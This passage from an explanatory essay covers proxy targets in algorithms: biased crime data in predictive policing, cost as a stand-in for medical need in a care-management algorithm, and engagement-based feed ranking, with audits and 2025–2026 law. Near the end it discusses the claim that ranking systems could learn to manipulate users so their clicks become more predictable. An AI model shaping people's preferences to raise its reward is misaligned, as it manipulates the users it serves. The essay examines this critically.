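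The choice of drug crime matters more. Drug users rarely report themselves, so most of the records come from police activity, whereas victims report burglaries and car thefts. To show how much difference this makes, the table applies the urn formula for a mixture of discovered and reported crimes to the two Oakland areas with rates of 3.69 and 2.82. The right share for the area with the higher rate is 56.7 per cent.

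| Share of records that officers discovered | Share of patrols sent to the busier area |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57.0% |
| 34% | 59.9% |
| 83% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

In this model, the feedback loop has little effect if officers discover about one crime in twenty, but it becomes serious when nearly all the records come from patrols. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol 300 times for each case and found it less stable than the urn model. Its predictions varied widely between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback after they added many reported crimes.

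### When victims report unequally

All these calculations assume that residents report the same share of crime everywhere. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova dropped that assumption in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). They simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often people in each district were victims and how often they went to the police. They trained a hot-spot model only on crimes that victims reported, so patrols added nothing to the data.

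The predicted hot spots still moved from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting to districts where people reported more, including some with only moderate crime. The police could therefore neglect one district and over-patrol another even without a feedback loop. Discounting discovered crimes wouldn't help, because the data contained none. The type of model tested was realistic, since Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, had built an earthquake-style model for deployment in the same city.

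Later simulations have not always included this effect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, applies one average reporting rate to every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. It also assumes that the chance of detecting a crime depends only on the number of officers, although officers may look harder in areas the software has marked as risky.

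### Audits and field trials

Simulations can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reports that independent evidence is scarce because the companies haven't released their raw data.

The Markup later obtained Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, Sankin and Mattu examined 23,631 of them from February to December 2018. Each named a type of crime and a place, which the police then did not patrol. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or under half a per cent, matched a later report of that type of crime.

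The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reasonably leaves out the places police patrolled, because if an officer visits and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred the crime. But if officers chose to visit the most plausible places, the audit left out the software's best predictions. The success rate also counts only reported crimes. If victims reported 40 per cent of crimes, the true rate would be about 1 per cent, which is still very low. Burglary is rare on any given block during any given shift, so judging whether the software was useful would also require knowing how often crimes occurred in places it didn't mark.

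In the main field trial, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm's predictions captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' did. In Los Angeles, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's each day, chosen at random. Patrols using the algorithm's map were associated with an average 7.4 per cent fall in crime, while those using the analyst's had no statistically significant effect.

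The trial measured recorded crime, which the algorithm had also been trained to predict. This is only a limited weakness, because the trial concerned burglary and vehicle crime, which victims mostly report themselves, and extra patrols would be more likely to add records than remove them. But a trial that relies on recorded crime can't show whether the algorithm missed places where victims don't report crimes. Some of the researchers, including Mohler, also had a financial interest in PredPol.

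In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and Mohler used the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias in arrests. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analyst's. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm marked, but not after adjusting for the higher crime rate there.

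This finding is compatible with the Oakland result because the two studies measured different things. Lum and Isaac compared where police would go with where people used drugs. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests when an analyst chose the patrols with arrests when an algorithm did, and both relied on police information. If the analyst and the algorithm shared a bias, the trial would find no difference between them. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't skew arrests more than existing practice did, at least for the crimes and the period it covered.

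### When the police have to lower the number

Another problem with using reported crime as a target is that it can fall even when crime doesn't, if fewer victims come forward or the police record fewer of their reports. Christiano's forecast about advanced AI uses it as an example for this reason.

New York's police department made reported crime a target in 1994 with CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their latest crime figures. The figures covered seven serious offences, including robbery, burglary and grand larceny, which is mainly theft of property worth more than $1,000. A commander could lower them by preventing crime, but also by having officers value stolen goods at less than $1,000, record a robbery as lost property, or discourage a victim from filing a report. A precinct with 1,000 serious offences in each of two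 years could show a 3 per cent fall by downgrading 30 reports in the second year, fewer than three a month.

In a survey by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, more than 100 retired senior officers said that the pressure had led to manipulation of the statistics. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors and took his complaints to the department's auditors. An internal investigation, which the Village Voice made public in 2012, concluded that the precinct had deliberately under-reported crime. In 2013 a committee appointed by the police commissioner found some support for claims that certain precincts routinely downgraded offences, and concluded that misclassification might appreciably affect some reported crime rates.

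New York's long decline in crime was nevertheless real. Murders, which are hard to reclassify, fell from more than 2,200 in 1990 to fewer than 500 in 2009. Franklin Zimring, in *The City That Became Safe* (2011), checked police figures against independent sources such as health records and insurance claims and found similar falls. Downgrading matters more for the small year-to-year changes that commanders had to answer for.

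Reported crime can also rise because the police are doing better. In the model of Bolivia in *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), the chance that a victim reports a crime depends on trust in institutions and protection for witnesses. A reform that earns trust can therefore increase reports even if the number of victims stays the same. A police chief whose only target was fewer reports would have a reason to avoid that reform.

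A victim survey offers a check that the police can't alter, but it is too imprecise to catch small distortions. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports that the US survey's rate of aggravated assault fell by 31 per cent in 2025, while the FBI's count from police records fell by 7.2 per cent. The survey's published standard errors are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, a range that includes the FBI's figure. A national survey this imprecise can't detect 30 downgraded reports in one precinct.

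### The law in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Under the European Commission's guidelines, predictions about places generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular person. A predictive policing program like PredPol could therefore remain legal.

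The United Kingdom relies on general data-protection and equality law. Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but Amnesty International UK, in *Automated Racism* (2025), counted 32 forces that had used place-based prediction. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI-assisted map of crime in England and Wales that would use data from the police, councils and social services and be ready by 2030.

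The United States has no federal statute specifically on predictive policing, so cities and police departments have largely decided whether to use it. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early user, banned predictive policing the same year. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, known for its gunshot detectors, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology and sells its own patrol-planning software.

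## Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Insurance records have a gap like the one in crime records, because they show the care patients received, which may be less than they needed. US health systems have still used predicted spending to decide which patients get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affected Black patients. The researchers had access to the inputs, scores and training label of a widely used commercial algorithm, which outsiders rarely get.

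### Choosing patients for extra care

A high-risk care-management programme gives patients with complicated health problems a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. The programme is expensive, so a health system can offer it to only a small share of patients. Ideally it would choose those who would benefit most, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need.

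Medical need has no natural unit, but spending can stand in for it. Insurers already have a claim for every bill, and adding up the dollars puts a broken hip and diabetes on the same scale. Sicker patients also receive more care on average, so spending tends to rise with illness. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending for the following year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, along with details such as age and sex, but not race.

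This was standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### A perfect prediction that picks the wrong patient

Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat properly. Daniel has three conditions and gets all the care he needs, so his bill is $9,000. Ruth has four, which would cost $12,000 to treat, but her clinic is two bus rides away and she can't take time off work, so she goes without $4,500 of care and her bill is $7,500. An algorithm that predicts both bills to the dollar gives Daniel the higher score. If the programme has one place left, he gets it, although Ruth is sicker.

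If each condition costs b dollars to treat and a patient goes without d dollars of care, the bill for n conditions is bn − d. If two patients have the same bill but only one went without care, that patient has d/b more conditions. Here b is $3,000 and d is $4,500, so the difference is 1.5 conditions. Predicting the bills more accurately does not reduce this difference.

### Same score, more illness

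Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores.

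The scores did, however, predict cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent, they were $35,541 and $34,059. As with Amazon's résumé tool, a check against the training label would have found almost nothing wrong, even if the developer had checked each race separately.

Comparing spending with illness reveals the fault. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients' care. Black patients' overall average was higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Their care involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

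Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. The paper suggests that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that mistrust or discrimination may also reduce the care Black patients receive. It cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

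To estimate how the bias affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict, and it never replaced a Black patient with a sicker White one.

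Doctors had the final say for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and by the paper's test the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

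### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the 3 per cent of patients that each algorithm scored highest, among those not used in training.

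| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group also accounted for 41 per cent more of the chronic conditions than the group selected by cost, though about a quarter less of the spending. A developer who compared the algorithms only on how well they predicted total cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

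After this analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the inputs and the training method. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

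Some improvement on this measure was likely because the new label included health. The result also comes from existing records, so it doesn't show whether patients chosen by the new scores became healthier. The researchers planned to help the manufacturer build better health measures into a later version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, they also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms.

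### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the general problem as predicting A while hoping for B. Here A is spending and B is health. Spending depends partly on health and partly on other things, such as access to care, so an algorithm that gets better at predicting spending may simply be getting better at predicting access. Adding more patients to the training data won't fix this, because their spending also depends on access.

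Giving an algorithm more detail about each patient can make its choice of patients worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case and examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. An extra input usually improves predictions of the label, but it can worsen predictions of the outcome the developer cares about. Ruth's address, for example, would help an algorithm predict her low bill, and using it could push her further down the list.

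Diagnoses have a similar problem. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used patients' earlier diagnoses to predict strokes. A previous stroke was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.302, but a previous accidental injury came close at 0.285. A benign breast lump, colon cancer screening and sinusitis also ranked among the top six, although the estimates for screening and sinusitis were too imprecise to rule out chance.

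Past injuries probably predicted stroke because people who see a doctor about an injury are also more likely to see one about the symptoms of a stroke, rather than because injuries cause strokes. A stroke enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, so the model was partly predicting who would seek care. Death doesn't depend on a diagnosis in this way, and when the researchers predicted death within 30 days, the coefficient for accidental injury was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

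*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* warns that predictors like these can make a model work less well for people who use little health care. It also tells developers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

Labels based on expert judgement can also carry over the limits of that judgement. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study of knee pain. Doctors use a standard grade to rate the severity of arthritis from an X-ray, but the grade explains only about a tenth of the variation in pain. The racial gap in pain scores was 10.6 points, and 9.7 points remained after adjusting for the grade. A model trained to reproduce the grades would have missed what they miss. Researchers instead trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays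 alone. It found signs in the knee that the grade had missed, and these explained more of the racial gap.

### Whether diagnoses are a better measure of need

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for medical need. Doctors can record a condition only after seeing the patient, so someone who avoids doctors may look healthy in both diagnoses and bills. A model trained on the count will rank patients with undiagnosed illnesses too low. The count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

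This probably doesn't account for the racial gap. If Black patients received less care, doctors probably missed more of their illnesses, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which don't depend on a diagnosis, also showed worse health among Black patients, though these measurements exist only for patients who came in for care.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need in an audit:

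- It must not depend on the training label or on the features used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of care.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

Diagnoses may not meet the last condition, because the care-management algorithm used earlier diagnoses as inputs. Blood test results are more suitable because the algorithm didn't use them. If no available measure meets all three conditions, *RISED* treats the audit as informative only and does not fail the model.

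### Whether the buyer wants lower costs

A health system might reply that it chose to predict cost because it wants to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of the programme's purpose. For some uses, cost is the intended target rather than a proxy. An insurer setting next year's budget, for example, wants to know next year's bills, and this algorithm predicted them well.

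A care-management programme can save money only on treatment that better care would make unnecessary. A nurse's phone calls might keep someone with heart failure out of hospital, but they won't make a planned hip replacement cheaper. According to evidence the paper cites, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label than total cost for a buyer who wants savings. In the experiment, the group selected by avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 per cent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the group selected by total cost. Even the group selected by the health label accounted for 18.2 per cent, so choosing that label would have sacrificed very little.

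### Audits, a trial and new rules

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the algorithm in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using artificial records that the original researchers had released in place of the confidential ones. They converted its scores into predictions of the number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the true average was 1.36, so the algorithm looked accurate overall even when checked against health.

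Grouping patients with similar medical histories revealed the errors. For patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions, while in the four healthier groups they were too high. In a separate grouping, the 3 per cent of patients with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease had a predicted average of 4.3 conditions and an actual average of 7.7. The cost-based scores therefore understated the needs of the sickest patients of both races. This affected Black patients more because 49 per cent of their records fell in the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33 per cent of White patients' records. Some of the racial gap remained within that group.

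Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on the number of conditions and found no detectable error in any group. This evidence is limited because they tested the model against the same kind of label they had trained it on. They also used artificial records, which can't show how much the results would vary among real patients.

A developer may be able to compare labels for bias before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a way to do this with three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It used records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

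Cost is still used as a target. MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs each month. It randomly assigns half of them to be contacted about a care programme and the rest to a ten-month waiting list. Syfrah's listing of the trial includes reducing unplanned acute care among the aims, which is closer to avoidable cost than to total cost. The trial can test whether the programme helps patients with high predicted costs, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs would have benefited more, because they aren't eligible.

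In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty would probably have applied to the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex. But a review of its inputs alone would have missed the racial bias, which came from the label.

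The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. These systems include ones that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which considers data bias in light of the Act, argues that some measurement bias is inevitable and is especially harmful when it skews labels against a vulnerable group. The Act will also require developers to state what they assume their data measure. For a care-management algorithm trained on cost, they would have to state the assumption that spending measures need.

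## Clicks and watch time as a stand-in for what users value

Social networks and video sites choose much of what people see by predicting clicks, replies and viewing time. But a click shows only that someone opened a video, not whether they were glad they did. People can respond only to what a site shows them, so its choices also affect the data it learns from next.

### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens a social media app, the software gathers posts that she could see. For each one, it predicts the chance that she will like it, reply to it, watch it to the end, and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

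score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted chance of one kind of response, and each w is that response's weight. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's version from April 2023, which used ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

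The table compares two invented posts, using three of the weights that Facebook adopted in 2018.

| Response | Weight | Chance for a friend's holiday photo | Chance for a political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Long comment | 30 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.24** |

The political post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If every response had a weight of 1, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.225 to the post's 0.13. The models only predict what the user will do, and the weights determine which responses count as success, so the weighted sum is the feed's objective.

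### Billions of clicks, thousands of survey answers

Sites could ask people what they value, but they would get far fewer answers than clicks. Facebook users clicked "like" about 63 billion times a week, according to a 2020 document described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). When Facebook ran surveys to help set its 2018 ranking weights, it questioned about 69,000 people. A survey of that size can't supply the predictions a feed needs for every user and every new post. Ordinary use produces clicks without a survey, as it does presses of the thumbs-up button in a chatbot.

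Click records are also more complete than crime reports or diagnoses, because the site can record every click, though not why the person clicked.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube was using machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose quickly. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, describes the drawback in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try another video. The system counted each click as a success, even when the video disappointed the viewer.

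On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20 per cent in a day, but just as many people kept visiting. Watch time then grew by 50 per cent a year.

YouTube argued at the time that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. The fall in views suggests that many of the earlier clicks were worth little to viewers. The growth in watch time is weaker evidence that viewers were happier, because YouTube was now optimising for it. Longer viewing also let the company show more advertisements, so it had a reason to prefer this measure even if viewers were no happier.

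Goodrow later acknowledged that not all watch time is equal, and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only videos rated four or five towards what it calls "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts their ratings. YouTube checks these predictions against answers kept out of the training data, which tests how well the model predicts ratings but not whether highly rated videos are worth watching. Goodrow points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also uses trained evaluators' judgments of quality, which can override the other signals.

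Watch time can also mislead because a viewer may stay to the end waiting for a payoff that never comes, according to a YouTube director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its proxy in 2018 because it thought it was giving too much weight to time spent. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and Adam Mosseri, who oversaw the News Feed, said the company was undervaluing people's interactions with one another. Facebook began ranking posts by a measure called "meaningful social interactions".

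Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook set the weights in little over a month. Facebook surveyed people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, so the weights partly reflected what kept people posting. A reply to an event invitation earned 15 points. Facebook could multiply a score by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

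Through 2018 the change increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. But in November an internal memo reported that links attracted more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019 another memo recorded complaints from European political parties that the new ranking rewarded provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent.

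The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and nobody compared them with similar parties unaffected by the change. *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, from Fox Business, covers the company's reply. If the parties' account is right, the ranking changed what people wrote as well as selecting from existing posts, much as banks and borrowers can respond to a monetary target.

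The evidence about the "angry" emoji is better. From 2017, Facebook counted a reaction emoji as much as five likes. All five new reactions had the same weight, so Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects to accounts that single out anger. Anger was the least used, with 429 million clicks a week. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3 per cent as much as all the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news.

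Facebook reduced the weight of the anger reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to Merrill and Oremus, its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. The change to anger may not account for the whole improvement, because Facebook changed other weights in the same period. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment of one full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

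### An audit of Twitter

Outsiders rarely get to compare a feed with what users say they want, but Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet's tone, how it made the person feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

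People may see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts, which is why the comparison with the most recent tweets matters. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis method before collecting the data. The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
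|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

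If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed expressed more anger than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological one. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

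The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and partisanship than Twitter's.

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced partisanship and hostility, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This ranking could therefore leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones reduced hostility sharply without this side effect.

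A real feed could draw on far more than twenty tweets, which might include civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study captured each feed at only one moment, so it can't show whether the effects on readers lasted.

### When more watching is worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a site could serve people badly even if its only aim were to please them. They imagine a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill, but the host sees an empty bowl either way.

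The model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side, and treats the considered side's wishes as what she really wants. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her. With probability p, the video appeals to her impulses, and she watches the next one whether or not she wants more. While she wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average, and watching it means giving up W, the value of what she could have done instead.

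On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. The net value of her session is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
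| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Better videos, moderate pull | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

If a site's operators track only viewing, they conclude that users are happier when a session grows from 5 videos to 9. Users may be happier if the videos got better, but if the videos only became harder to stop watching, the session has lost four-fifths of its value.

With p at 0.9, the user would watch 14 videos and end up 4 points worse off than if she had stayed away. In the model, she is assumed to foresee this, so she stops opening the app. Engagement can therefore rise steadily and then collapse, which fits the case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

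We can't use the model to work out how often this happens, because nobody observes p and q directly. The model also rests on the assumption that considered wishes always outrank impulses, which someone who enjoys spending an evening watching videos aimlessly might dispute.

### Whether behaviour is a better guide than surveys

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Its defenders can say that watching a video takes time, while answering a survey takes almost no effort and lets people claim better taste than they have. Behavioural data also covers every user. Platforms' experiments support part of this case, since ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a service.

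A person's behaviour can give conflicting evidence of what she values. She may click on a video, abandon it after five seconds and delete the app a month later. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, distinguishes engagement from "retentiveness", how much seeing an item causes a user to keep coming back. A site can count clicks directly but needs experiments to estimate retentiveness.

When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. If clicks on those videos had reliably shown what people wanted, demoting them should have reduced viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier.

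Surveys also have faults, as the flat-Earth videos and the one-sided Twitter feed show, but that doesn't make clicks a good measure of value. The case for judging value by behaviour is stronger for long-run behaviour, such as whether people return after months of using a feed, though even that can reflect habit.

### Whether feeds make people more predictable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized a stronger claim, that ranking systems change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Suppose one person clicks on nine in ten posts from a single political camp, while another has varied tastes and clicks on five in ten of whatever she sees. A system that is rewarded for every click gains if it can make the second person click like the first. Training could reinforce showing posts that have this effect, even if no engineer intended it.

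A recommendation system has an incentive to change a user only if it gets credit for her later clicks, rather than just predicting her response to the next post. YouTube said in 2012 that it considered successive views as well as the next one, so the incentive may exist in some systems, though that doesn't show that any of them has learned to exploit it.

The evidence on whether feeds change people is mixed. Many observers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains that this is hard to settle because a person's viewing history reflects both what she wanted and what the site recommended. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached such videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. They also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023,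 in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. But an experiment on individual users would miss wider effects, such as political parties writing angrier posts for everyone.

None of these studies measured whether people became easier to predict. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two ranking systems for several months, then compare how accurately one fixed model predicted each group's choices among the same posts. Without such a test, the claim is plausible but has little direct support.

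### Putting survey answers into the ranking

Some companies have added survey-based signals to live feeds. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey data to predict how well a video matches a user's interests. Facebook gives high-scoring videos a modest boost and demotes low-scoring ones. Meta reports more high-quality niche videos and higher rates of liking, sharing and following. The last three are engagement measures, so they show that the change didn't reduce engagement, but they are weaker evidence that users were better off.

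The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes two other uses. The dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went, which is much closer to what they want from the app than time spent swiping. Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launching them.

Experiments across the industry suggest that adding surveys and quality measures to engagement signals can improve retention more than using engagement signals alone. Effects on well-being or polarisation are usually too small for an ordinary platform experiment to detect.

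### Courts and regulators in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. US law largely shields companies from liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the judge therefore told jurors to disregard the content the woman saw. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

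Meta blamed her difficulties on other causes, including her home life, but her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor. The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't show how often such designs cause harm. The trial judge refused to overturn it, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* lists the changes the Commission wants, including an end to infinite scroll, effective screen-time breaks and a different recommender system. TikTok rejects the findings and could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook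 and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July.

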